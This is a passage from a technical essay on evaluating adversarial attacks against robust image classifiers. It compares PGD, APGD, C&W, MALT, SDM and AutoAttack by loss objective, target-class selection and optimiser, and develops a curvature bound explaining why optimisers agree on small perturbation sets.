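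The APGD and PGD scores need to be compared image by image. If an evaluator treated them as coming from two separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.70 points, and the gap of 0.73 would look like noise. That standard error includes the chance variation from drawing easy or hard images, which affects both attacks equally when they run on the same images.

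The gap needed to distinguish a real difference from chance therefore depends on how many images the two attacks disagree on. If one attack breaks everything the other does and six images more, the gap is 0.06 points, and an exact version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the attacks disagree on 341 images, as PGD and C&W do, the gap has to reach 0.37 points. Readers can't tell which case applies when an evaluator reports only totals.

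The ensemble results of Xie and colleagues allow the same calculation on a stronger model, because the combined score of two attacks shows how many images each breaks that the other misses. On WideResNet-70-16 (a), PMA broke 67 images that PGD with the probability margin missed, and PGD broke none that PMA missed, so the gap of 0.67 points is clearly real. PMA's lead over MD, an earlier attack with the same two stages but a logit-based margin, is less certain. PMA broke 10 images that MD missed, and MD broke 3 that PMA missed. If the two attacks were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time, according to an exact test.

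The test shows whether a gap would probably persist on new images of the same kind, but not whether it would hold for other models or what caused it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, APGD had ten starting points and PGD had one long run, so the 73 extra images may be due as much to the restarts as to APGD's step rule. Across their 24 combinations of network, dataset and training method at this budget, APGD leads PGD by an average of 0.74 points. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, where both optimisers had 100 steps, its average lead with cross-entropy is 0.18 points.

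Weaker models could explain part of that difference, but how an attack divides its steps can change a score by this much. When Xie and colleagues split PMA's 100 steps among five restarts, robust accuracy rose by 0.23 to 0.46 points on the six models they tested, more than the usual gap between PGD and APGD.

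## Why the objective and the target class matter more than the optimiser

On the 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin in PGD lowers robust accuracy by an average of 2.63 points, about fifteen times the gap between PGD and APGD. The drop ranges from 1.18 to 8.35 points. The step rule and the number of steps stay the same, so the whole difference comes from the function the attack maximises.

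### Four objectives and their gradients

All four objectives below start from the logits. Let r be the right class and s the strongest wrong class, meaning the wrong class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the table, z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The gradients are those Xie and colleagues list, rearranged.

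| Objective | Formula | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log pᵣ | Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇zᵣ), summed over the wrong classes |
| Margin | zₛ − zᵣ | ∇zₛ − ∇zᵣ |
| DLR | (zₛ − zᵣ) / (z₁ − z₃) | (∇zₛ − (1 − t) ∇zᵣ − t ∇z₃) / (zᵣ − z₃) |
| Probability margin | pₛ − pᵣ | pᵣ ∇(−log pᵣ) + pₛ ∇(log pₛ) |

The expression for the DLR gradient applies while the model still classifies the input correctly. In it, t = (zᵣ − zₛ) / (zᵣ − z₃), which lies between 0 and 1.

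PGD and APGD step along the sign of the gradient under an ℓ∞ budget, so multiplying the objective by a positive number doesn't change their steps. The direction of each step depends on how the objective combines the gradients of the separate logits.

Cross-entropy pushes towards each wrong class in proportion to its current probability. If the right class has probability 0.80 and two wrong classes have 0.10 each, the attack pushes equally towards both, although only one of them needs to overtake the right class. The margin loss pushes only towards the most probable wrong class.

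Because DLR is a ratio, multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change it. The division also brings in a third class. Suppose the right class has a logit of zᵣ = 5 and the next two have zₛ = 3 and z₃ = 2.8. Then t is about 0.91, and the gradient points along ∇zₛ − 0.09 ∇zᵣ − 0.91 ∇z₃. Most of the downward push falls on the third class and very little on the right one. Close runners-up are likely when there are a thousand classes, which may be why PGD with DLR is weaker than PGD with cross-entropy on eight of the eleven ImageNet models, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

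The probability margin falls between cross-entropy and the margin. Its gradient adds the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, with weight pᵣ, to the gradient of a targeted version that raises log pₛ, with weight pₛ. Early in an attack, pᵣ is much larger than pₛ, so the search pushes towards many wrong classes. When the prediction is about to change, the two weights are equal and the gradient points in exactly the same direction as the margin's. Xie and colleagues attribute the objective's strength to this mixture.

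### Why a higher cross-entropy need not cause an error

Consider two possible outputs of a three-class model, with the right class listed first:

| Probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | right | 0.92 | −0.29 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Cross-entropy ranks the output 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 higher, even though the model is still right there. The other three objectives are positive exactly when the model is wrong, so they rank the outputs correctly. An attacker who checks the prediction after every step would notice a success, but following the cross-entropy gradient may never produce one.

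Cross-entropy determines whether a prediction is correct only when it is low enough or high enough. Below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction must be right. Above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 on CIFAR-10, the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class has more and the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, this range extends to ln 1000 ≈ 6.91.

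Liu and colleagues call a failed attack with a high loss a "high-loss non-adversarial example". In their example, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) each perturb the same CIFAR-10 image. One version has a cross-entropy of 1.196, but the attack failed because the model still gives 30.25% to the right class and 20.24% to the strongest wrong class. The other has a lower cross-entropy, 1.057, yet the attack succeeded because the model gives 57.45% to a wrong class and 34.74% to the right one.

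To find out how often this happens, they trained six robust CIFAR-10 networks and published counts for three of them. On each of the three, C&W broke between 190 and 202 images that PGD had not. The PGD versions of these images had a cross-entropy about 0.1 higher on average than the C&W versions. Because this is an average, PGD may have reached a lower loss on some of the images, so the counts are upper limits on the number of high-loss failures. The counts also cover only PGD's failures, and the overlap counts in the previous section showed that C&W misses some images that PGD breaks.

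Liu and colleagues also give a formula for how closely the direction that lowers the right class's probability matches the one that raises the strongest wrong class's probability. For output probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, it gives a cosine similarity of about 0.57, where 1 would mean identical directions. The directions differ because lowering the right class's logit also raises the third class's probability, whereas raising the strongest wrong class's logit lowers it.

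### Choosing the class to aim for

Even an attack with the right objective can aim for the wrong class. Let mᵢ = zᵢ − zᵣ be the margin of wrong class i. If mᵢ is linear throughout an ℓ∞ perturbation set, its highest value in the set is

mᵢ(x) + ε ‖∇mᵢ(x)‖₁

because each pixel contributes ε times the absolute value of its gradient entry. (The formula ignores pixels already close to 0 or 1.) The best target is the class for which this sum is largest. Dividing −mᵢ by the gradient norm gives the smallest budget that would make class i win. Here are three classes at ε = 8/255:

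| Class | Margin before the attack | ℓ₁ norm of its gradient | Highest margin in the set | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 20 | −0.37 | 12.8/255 |
| B | −1.5 | 60 | 0.38 | 6.4/255 |
| C | −1.8 | 40 | −0.55 | 11.5/255 |

Class A has the highest logit of the three, so an untargeted margin attack starts by increasing A's margin. If the signs of A's and B's gradients are unrelated, the corner that is best for A leaves B's margin near −1.5. The attack ends at −0.37 and the evaluator records the image as robust, even though an attack targeting B could have succeeded. A better optimiser can't raise A's margin above −0.37, which is its maximum.

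Even on a linear model, the untargeted objective can have a separate peak for each class. Each class's margin is linear and has a single best value, but the untargeted objective is the highest of these margins.

A multi-targeted attack avoids the problem by running once for each wrong class, which takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 but would take 999 on ImageNet. At 100 steps per run, that would be 99,900 steps per image, so AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Its targeted runs would not include B if nine other wrong classes had higher logits.

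Xie and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much the extra targets help. After running their PMA attack, they added APGD with the probability margin, in an untargeted and a nine-target version. On all models except the mixing model, the untargeted version broke 1 to 8 images out of 10,000 beyond those PMA had broken, and the targeted version broke 5 to 19. The targeted version broke more images than the untargeted one on every model, but it used nine times as many steps.

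### MALT: choosing targets by distance and speed

MALT, the attack by Melamed and colleagues, takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and computes a score for each:

score = (zᵢ − zᵣ) / ‖∇zᵢ − ∇zᵣ‖

MALT scores each class by dividing the gap between its logit and the predicted class's logit by how fast a change in the image can close that gap. It sorts the classes by this score, starting with the one that seems to need the smallest change, and runs targeted APGD with the DLR loss on the first nine. It stops as soon as one run succeeds.

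Melamed and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, this score identifies the class that needs the smallest change in Euclidean length. Their experiments use ℓ∞ budgets, for which the matching denominator is the ℓ₁ norm from the previous section. The two norms often rank classes similarly, but their rankings can differ. MALT also computes its scores only once, at the original image, so a good ranking depends on the gradients staying roughly the same during the attack.

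MALT finds target classes that AutoAttack misses. It broke two ImageNet images that AutoAttack could not, by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. But such images are rare. On five ImageNet models, MALT's robust accuracy is 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's, or one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 models, the difference is 0 to 0.07 points.

The CIFAR-100 figures need some caution, because Melamed and colleagues kept the best of five MALT runs on each model but took AutoAttack's scores from the RobustBench leaderboard. They say they counted only extra images that MALT broke by targeting a class outside AutoAttack's nine, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

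The saving in compute is much clearer. In the worst case, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the network per image, including 100 to compute the scores, while AutoAttack needs 9,727. In measured running time, MALT was about five times faster on ImageNet and about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues also report that MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, so one optimiser with well-chosen targets matched an ensemble of four attacks.

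The optimiser still had to be suitable. On the ImageNet model Swin-L, replacing APGD with FAB while keeping MALT's targeting raised robust accuracy from 59.84% to 60.64%. The attack was therefore 0.80 points weaker, a larger difference than any gain MALT made over AutoAttack. However, FAB doesn't maximise DLR, so the swap changed the objective as well as the optimiser.

In these results, target choice makes a difference of between a few hundredths and about two tenths of a point on most strong models, roughly the same as the gap between PGD and APGD. It can decide the result on an individual image, but it affects the total far less than replacing cross-entropy does.

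### SDM: changing the objective during the attack

Liu and colleagues designed Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) to avoid high-loss failures. It uses ordinary PGD steps and changes the objective in stages. A 500-step run has four cycles, each with five stages of 25 steps, and every stage starts where the previous one ended.

In stage 1, SDM minimises pᵣ. The gradient of −pᵣ is pᵣ times the gradient of cross-entropy, so apart from rounding errors the signs are identical and stage 1 is simply PGD with cross-entropy. In stage n, from the second onwards, SDM maximises a ratio. While the attack has not yet succeeded, the ratio simplifies to

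(pₛ − pᵣ) / (pₛ − qₙ)

where qₙ is the nth-highest probability, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In stage 2, qₙ is the same as pₛ, so only the constant remains and the objective is the probability margin on a different scale. From stage 3 onwards, the ratio also rises when the third, fourth or fifth class loses probability. This frees probability for the strongest wrong class.

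The first two stages closely resemble PMA, so SDM's new parts are the later stages and the repeated cycles.

The later stages seem to help when there are few steps. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with a method called MART and attacked it with ten steps. Two stages of five steps broke 48.22% of CIFAR-10 images, while five stages of two steps broke 52.78%. The average gain over eight combinations of network, dataset and training method was 3.4 percentage points.

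On the robust CIFAR-10 networks where C&W had beaten PGD on 190 to 202 images, SDM failed on only 16 to 20 of those images.

### How much of SDM's lead comes from the optimiser

SDM broke an average of 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points more images than APGD, depending on the network and dataset, and 4.5 to 5.5 points more than PGD. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each attack broke on four ResNet-34 networks at a budget of 8/255. MART, HAT and LOAT are later variants of adversarial training.

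| Training method | PGD | APGD | C&W | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.55 | 57.28 | 56.28 | 58.79 | 58.70 |
| MART | 48.47 | 49.37 | 53.70 | 54.43 | 55.10 |
| HAT | 46.91 | 47.66 | 50.63 | 52.92 | 53.24 |
| LOAT | 45.10 | 45.96 | 49.28 | 51.04 | 51.39 |

Liu and colleagues don't say whether they ran APGD with cross-entropy or DLR, the two objectives it comes with. They seem to have used cross-entropy, because APGD scores within a point of PGD on all four networks, and they describe PGD as maximising cross-entropy. On the MART, HAT and LOAT networks, C&W, whose usual objective contains the margin, breaks 3 to 4.3 points more than APGD.

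On the eight CIFAR networks where Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack, it beat their APGD baseline by an average of 4.5 points. AutoAttack also relies heavily on APGD, but not only with cross-entropy, so its higher scores are further evidence that the objective and target class matter more than the optimiser. SDM trails AutoAttack by an average of 0.25 points, and this gap is therefore a better guide to SDM's strength than its lead of about four points over APGD.

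Over all 24 combinations of network, dataset and training method, SDM beats APGD by an average of 4.3 points and C&W by 1.8, so C&W alone recovers much of SDM's lead over APGD. C&W may search differently from PGD, so this comparison doesn't isolate the objective as cleanly as the experiments by Xie and colleagues do.

A weak objective can also distort comparisons between defences. The MART network is 8.1 points more robust than the one with standard adversarial training when measured with PGD, but only 3.6 points more robust when measured with AutoAttack. More than half of MART's apparent advantage comes from images that PGD failed to break. Switching to APGD would hardly have helped, since the difference is still 7.9 points.

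On ImageNet, replacing cross-entropy with a margin on the logits may weaken an attack. Liu and colleagues also attacked five robust ImageNet models at a budget of 8/255, twice the usual one. C&W broke fewer images than PGD on all five, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. APGD broke 0.2 to 0.7 points more than PGD, and SDM a further 1.0 to 2.3. Xie and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern at the usual budget. PGD was slightly stronger with cross-entropy than with the logit margin on three of their eleven ImageNet models, but the probability margin beat both on all eleven.

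### A study that found large differences

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the relative strength of attacks depends heavily on the dataset, the norm and whether the model is robust. This seems to conflict with the small gaps between PGD and APGD.

They split known attacks into interchangeable parts: four objectives, four optimisers, three ways of weighting the gradient by input feature, three norms, an optional random start and an optional tanh change of variables. Combining the parts in every way gives 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They tested these on standard and adversarially trained models for seven datasets, three of images and four covering phishing websites, network intrusions and malware.

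To rank the attacks, they plotted the model's accuracy under each one against the budget it used. They then traced the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each budget and measured the area between that line and each attack's own curve, with a smaller area meaning a better attack.

The rankings changed a lot on some robust models. Under an ℓ₂ budget on MNIST, the ten best attacks against the standard model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the robust one. Sheatsley and colleagues also ran 1,690 comparisons between pairs of components, each under a condition such as a particular dataset. In 334 of them, the share of tests won by one component changed by at least 10 percentage points between standard and robust models.

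If hundreds of attacks have similar scores, an attack can fall hundreds of places in the ranking while its score barely changes. The area also covers the whole range of budgets, whereas robust accuracy on RobustBench is measured at a single budget. Large changes in these rankings can therefore occur even when robust accuracy at 8/255 differs only slightly.

The 576 combinations also include many weak ones. Attacks using the tanh change of variables did worse in all 86 statistically significant comparisons that involved it. On MNIST, the worst ℓ∞ attack that brought accuracy below 1% needed a normalised budget of 0.97. It combined Adam, the change of variables and cross-entropy, and so was similar to the version of Adam that did badly in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

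The established ℓ∞ attacks behaved much more alike, and Sheatsley and colleagues describe their performance on MNIST as "near-identical". With cross-entropy, PGD and APGD both needed a budget of 0.29 to bring accuracy below 1%, so changing the optimiser made no difference to two decimal places. Switching APGD's objective to DLR cut the required budget to 0.24, a reduction of about a sixth.

The study's results on robust models also suggest that the choice of objective matters more than the choice between standard optimisers. Of the fifteen component comparisons that changed most between standard and robust models, eight concern the objective and only one concerns the optimiser.

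Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of paired tests on the robust CIFAR-10 model. They suggest that cross-entropy works well because the model was trained on the same loss. But Xie and colleagues later found that DLR was stronger than cross-entropy on all ten CIFAR-10 models they tested, with both PGD and APGD. The different scoring methods may explain the conflict, since DLR could be better at 8/255 and worse over the full range of budgets. Xie and colleagues' results are more relevant for estimating robust accuracy at 8/255, because they measured it at that budget and on much stronger models.

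## How a small perturbation set can make optimisers agree

Of the choices that make up an attack, the optimiser seems to matter least, at least when the choice is between PGD, APGD and ACG. One possible explanation is that the objective is almost linear inside such a small perturbation set, which leaves the optimiser little to decide. The argument has four premises:

1. Within the perturbation set, the objective is close to linear.
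2. A linear objective over an ℓ∞ set is highest at one corner, and the signs of the gradient identify that corner.
3. First-order optimisers, which use only gradients, reach that corner or a point about as good.
4. Few test inputs have a best reachable margin so close to zero that the remaining differences between optimisers decide the outcome.

The claim about corners is a mathematical fact, as the two-pixel example for FGSM showed. The best corner raises a linear objective with gradient g by ε‖g‖₁.

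Some optimisers miss the best point even on a linear model. Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked multiclass logistic regression, in which every logit is linear in the pixels, with an ℓ1 budget of 0.5. Without an attack, the model classified 92.68% of MNIST digits correctly. One Frank-Wolfe step lowered accuracy to 87.22% and three steps lowered it to 87.21%, so the extra steps made almost no difference, as expected for a linear model. Three steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 92.63%. PGD changed 569 pixel values on average, whereas the best attack on a linear objective uses the whole ℓ1 budget on one.

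### Bounding the gap

How close to linear does the objective have to be? Let f be the margin of one wrong class and g its gradient at the unaltered image x. Suppose that for any two points u and v in the perturbation set,

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖₁ ≤ β ‖u − v‖∞

The number β limits how fast the gradient can change. If no pixel value moves by more than 0.01, the changes in the gradient's entries add up to at most 0.01β.

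Now move in a straight line from x to x + δ. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from g by at most βtε in the ℓ1 norm. Since no pixel moves by more than ε over the whole journey, this difference affects the rate at which f rises by at most βtε². Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives a limit on how far f can stray from its linear approximation:

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩| ≤ βε²/2

The linear part can add at most ε‖g‖₁, and it adds exactly that at the corner FGSM chooses. Therefore

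highest value in the set ≤ f(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + βε²/2

value at the FGSM corner ≥ f(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − βε²/2

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that a single sign step has an optimality gap of at most βε².

APGD, ACG and Frank-Wolfe all visit the FGSM corner first if they start from the unaltered image. They have the same guarantee if they return the best point they visited.

PGD takes smaller steps, of size η, but can match FGSM's guaranteed gain. Step k raises f by at least η‖gₖ‖₁ − βη²/2, and the gradient's ℓ1 norm at that step is still at least ‖g‖₁ − βkη. Adding these gains over the first ε/η steps, or four steps if η = ε/4, gives ε‖g‖₁ − βε²/2, the same guarantee as for FGSM.

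A random start weakens the guarantee because the first gradient may come from a point up to 2ε from the best one. For APGD, this raises the upper bound on the gap to 4βε².

The same reasoning covers an optimiser that gets stuck. Chen and colleagues measure convergence with the Frank-Wolfe gap, which for an ℓ∞ budget is

ε‖gₖ‖₁ − ⟨gₖ, δₖ⟩

This is how much further f would rise if it were linear from the current point. When it reaches zero, a first-order optimiser has no direction left to follow, although the point may only be a local peak. If the limit on curvature holds, no other point in the set can be more than 2βε² higher. So when βε² is small enough, an optimiser that stops at a local peak loses little, even if there are many such peaks.

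An example with two pixels shows that the limit for a single sign step can't be improved. Let

f(δ) = τδ₁ − τδ₂ + 50δ₁δ₂

where τ is a tiny positive number. Here β = 100. The gradient at the centre is (τ, −τ), so FGSM goes to the corner (ε, −ε), where f is about −50ε². The highest value is at (ε, ε), where f equals 50ε². The gap is almost exactly 100ε², or βε². It arises because the best direction for each pixel depends on what the other pixel does.

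Optimisers with small gaps can still return different images, as long as the pixels they disagree about barely affect the margin. If a pixel's gradient changes sign between x and another point in the set, it must change by at least its original size. So for all the pixels whose gradient flips sign between x and any one other point, the sizes of the gradient entries at x add up to at most βε. With β = 100 and a budget of 8/255, this bound is about 3.1. If ‖g‖₁ is 60, these pixels account for at most about 5% of it, though they may be far more than 5% of the pixels.

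### Where the derivation needs care

The bound applies to one wrong class at a time. An untargeted margin depends on whichever wrong class is strongest, and its gradient jumps when that class changes, so no finite β describes it. In the previous section's example with classes A, B and C, every class's margin was exactly linear, yet the untargeted attack finished 0.75 below the best reachable margin. The bound applies again if the attack runs once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. Near-linearity can therefore make the choice of optimiser unimportant while the choice of target class still matters.

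Cross-entropy makes the loss curved even in a network whose logits are exactly linear in the pixels. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) shows that if an attack changes the logits by Δz, cross-entropy can exceed its linear approximation in the logits by up to ¼‖Δz‖₂². Lowering the right class's logit by 1 and raising a wrong class's logit by 1 could therefore put the loss as much as 0.5 above that approximation.

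With only two classes, this curvature is harmless because cross-entropy increases with the margin, so both reach their maximum at the same point. With more classes, the weights on the wrong classes shift during the attack, which can change the gradient's direction. Two optimisers can also reach nearly equal cross-entropy with different margins, so the bound is less informative about attacks that maximise cross-entropy.

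The limit on β is an idealisation. Chen and colleagues assume a similar smoothness condition in their convergence proof and acknowledge that it doesn't hold for deep networks in general. Many networks are piecewise linear, and their gradient jumps where two pieces meet.

The argument does not need β. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) defines γ as the largest difference between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere in the perturbation set. Replacing βε²/2 with γ in the derivation gives a gap of at most 2γ for a single sign step, and the gradient only has to exist at x.

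Computing γ exactly is as hard as finding the best attack, so Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 steps of gradient search using Adam. This search can miss the largest difference, which makes the estimate a lower bound on γ. An optimiser that tends to miss sharp bends could therefore make a model look more linear than it is.

### Which inputs the attacks can disagree on

Suppose two attacks both have an optimality gap of at most βε², and let M be the highest margin in an input's perturbation set. If M is zero or less, both attacks fail. If M is greater than βε², both succeed, because each reaches a positive margin. The attacks can disagree only when M lies between 0 and βε².

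The effect on robust accuracy depends on how many inputs fall in that band. In an invented example with β = 100, suppose 5% of test inputs have best reachable margins spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a budget of 8/255, the band is about 0.098 wide and contains about 0.5% of the inputs. The table extends the example to other budgets, with ‖g‖₁ = 60.

| Budget | Gain if f were linear, ε‖g‖₁ | Largest gap, βε² | Gap as a share of the gain | Inputs in dispute, at most |
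|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.94 | 0.025 | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 1.88 | 0.098 | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 16/255 | 3.76 | 0.39 | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| 32/255 | 7.53 | 1.57 | 20.9% | 7.9% |

Doubling the budget doubles how much an attack can achieve but quadruples how far attacks can disagree. The last row is a rough extrapolation, because its band is wider than 1 and inputs may not be evenly spread across it. In practice, a larger budget also raises every input's best reachable margin, so a different group of inputs ends up with margins near zero. β may grow too, because the larger set covers more of the network's bends.

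These percentages are upper limits. The true gap may be much smaller than βε², and two attacks often fall short on the same inputs. A difference of 0.1 points therefore isn't enough to infer β. The objective could be nearly linear, or it could be strongly curved and both optimisers happen to do equally well or equally badly on it.

If the choice of attack affects the result on only 0.5% of inputs, two attacks should succeed on nearly the same images, as well as nearly the same number of them. On 10,000 images, their results can differ on at most about 50. In the counts by Liu and colleagues, the results of PGD and C&W differed on 341 images, but this bound doesn't apply to them because they maximise different objectives. The results of PGD and APGD, which appear to have used the same objective there, differed on about 75.

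The premise that few inputs lie near the threshold could fail even on a nearly linear model. If training left 30% of inputs with best reachable margins between 0 and 0.1, a gap of 0.098 could matter a great deal. An evaluator can roughly check this by running a strong attack on the margin and counting the inputs that finish just above or below zero.

### Why a small total change proves less

A simpler argument would be that an attack can't change the objective much within a small set, so all attacks must reach similar values. Its mathematical form is a Lipschitz bound, which limits the change in f directly:

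|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ λ ‖u − v‖∞

So f can rise by at most λε above its value at x. This limit shrinks with the budget, but even an attack that returns the unaltered image leaves an optimality gap of at most λε.

Xie and colleagues' top CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.27% of unaltered images correctly, and 71.10% after PMA with a budget of 8/255. Leaving every image unaltered counts as an attack within the same perturbation set, so any Lipschitz bound that is true of this model must allow two attacks to differ by at least 22.17 percentage points. Such a bound can't explain why PGD and APGD agree to within a tenth or two of a point.

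In the invented example, λ must be at least 60, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. At 8/255 the Lipschitz bound then leaves a band about 1.88 wide, compared with 0.098 from the curvature bound. The Lipschitz band is wider because that bound allows the directions in which f rises and falls to differ at every point, whereas the curvature bound requires one set of gradient signs to be nearly right throughout the set, so optimisers can follow them.

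### What "small" has to mean

Four properties are easy to confuse when people call a perturbation set small, and only one of them supports the argument.

Goodfellow and colleagues motivate small changes by the precision of images. An eight-bit image has steps of 1/255, and a classifier has no good reason to react to anything finer. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight times that step. Their MNIST experiments let each value move by 0.25, about eight times the CIFAR-10 budget, and people can still read the digits because the images are essentially black and white. At the same β, however, βε² would be about 64 times as large. How visible a change is depends on the image and doesn't determine the gap, which depends on the network's curvature.

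A radius of 8/255 sounds small because pixel values run from 0 to 1. If they ran from 0 to 255, the same radius would be 8 and β would be smaller by a factor of 255², so βε² would stay the same. We therefore can't infer anything about the gap from the radius alone.

Optimisers can also agree at a very small radius simply because they all fail. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier by optimisers that use only the model's outputs. At ε = 0.01, about 2.6/255, every optimiser was effectively blocked, while at 0.1 and 0.2 most of them changed the majority of predictions. None of them used gradients, so they may have missed adversarial examples within the smallest radius.

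Even a small perturbation set contains a huge number of options. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 2^3072 corners, a number with 925 digits, whether ε is 8/255 or a thousandth of that. Most corners are useless to an attacker. In the example with ‖g‖₁ = 60, if the gradient has the same magnitude for every pixel value, a random corner typically changes a linear f by only about 0.03, while the best corner raises it by 1.88. The best corner is easy to find only because a linear objective lets the attacker choose up or down separately for each of the 3,072 pixel values.

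The argument holds only if the perturbation set is small relative to the curvature. βε has to be small compared with ‖g‖₁, so that the gradient stays roughly constant across the set, and βε² has to be small compared with the spread of best reachable margins across test inputs. The share of inputs on which optimisers can disagree doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, because multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both β and the spread of margins by ten.

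High dimension makes this condition harder to satisfy than the size of ε suggests, because changes in the gradient can add up over many pixels, as the effects of tiny input changes do. Chen and colleagues state their smoothness condition with Euclidean distances and a constant L. Converting it to the norms used here allows β to be as large as dL, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the conversion guarantees a β of at most 100 only if L is at most about 0.033. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values, so at the same L the upper bound on βε² is about 12 times as large, even though the usual ε is half as large. These are worst cases, and a real network's β may be far below dL.

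### Where the idea comes from

The linearity premise comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived FGSM from it. They wanted to explain why adversarial examples exist and often fool several models at once. They did not ask whether stronger optimisers would agree.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" took FGSM's success as evidence that networks behave linearly. On MNIST, the attack caused error rates of 99.9% on a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. These results show that the gradient's signs are a good direction on undefended models, but not that the corner FGSM picks is close to the best point in the set, because an attack can succeed at a loss far below the maximum.

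Goodfellow and colleagues also saw a tension between linear models, which are easy to train, and models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack. This seems to count against using linearity to explain results on robust models. If robustness requires nonlinearity, optimisers should disagree more on robust models than on standard ones.

The two ideas are compatible if the nonlinearity lies mostly outside the perturbation sets. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can be constant near each training image and still give different images different labels. Such a network could be nearly flat around each image and bend sharply between images.

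Later researchers trained models to be more locally linear. Qin and colleagues prove that the loss after any allowed change is at most the original loss, plus the absolute change the gradient predicts, plus γ, so they penalise departures from linearity. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to stop models trained on one-step attacks from suddenly losing their resistance to multi-step attacks. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) bases its theory on local linearity, which it calls the "linearity hypothesis", but claims only that it holds partially for real classifiers.

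Researchers who study optimisers have been more doubtful. According to You and Lee, the attack problem is non-convex and a single FGSM step doesn't explore enough of the perturbation set. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. At every step size, its cross-entropy levelled off below APGD's, so the two optimisers did not find equally good points. This is consistent with the small-set argument if the difference in cross-entropy is within the bound and few inputs lie near the threshold.

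Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, come closest to the small-set explanation. They wanted to know how many attack steps adversarial training needs. A Frank-Wolfe attack returns a weighted average of corners, so its Euclidean length reveals how much the gradient's signs changed along the way. They divide this length by ε√d, the length of a change that ends at a corner, and call the result the distortion ratio. For two steps with the usual weights, if a share q of the signs changes, the ratio is

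√(1 − 8q/9)

The ratio is 1 when no signs change and about 0.95 when 10% do. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts conclude that extra steps bring diminishing returns when the ratio is high, because the attack stays near its early points. In an appendix, they add that a larger ε may require more iterations because the optimiser has a larger set to search.

High distortion is weaker evidence about the early steps than they suggest, because after 20 steps the first corner has a weight of only 1/210 in the average. If half the signs changed after the first step and none changed again, the ratio would still be 0.995, even though the attack would have finished far from the FGSM corner.

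The theorem that limits the distance from the first step also has too small a constant. With two steps and 10% of signs changed, it allows a distance of at most 0.30ε√d, but direct calculation gives 0.42ε√d. A high ratio after many steps shows that the later gradients agreed with one another, but not that one step would have been enough or that another optimiser would have reached an equally good corner.

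Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use their analysis to make training more efficient, not to explain why different optimisers give similar robust accuracies. Nobody seems to have published the full argument that a small perturbation set leads to matching scores. Its steps are standard results in optimisation, but whether they explain the scores depends on how close to linear robust models are and how many inputs lie near the threshold.

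## Tests of the explanation on robust models

The small-set argument limits how far optimisers can disagree, but PGD and APGD could score alike for other reasons. Each possible cause predicts something an evaluator can check:

| Possible cause of the agreement | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Robust training flattens the objective | At the same budget, attacks agree on robust models and disagree on standard ones |
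| The models trained on PGD attacks | Robust models trained in other ways show larger gaps |
| Benchmarks exclude models that defeat gradients | Robust models outside the benchmarks show larger gaps |
| Every attack has the same blind spot | Proofs, or searches that use no gradients, reveal many missed adversarial examples |

Flattening is part of the small-set argument, because a perturbation set is small only relative to the curvature of the objective. The question to test is whether a small ε would be enough to make attacks score almost the same without flattening.

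### The same budget on standard and robust models

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a ResNet-18 with ordinary CIFAR-10 training and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on adversarial examples. They then attacked the network from before and after fine-tuning with a budget of 4/255, half the usual one. One of the attacks was DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundaries between classes as flat and steps towards the nearest. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

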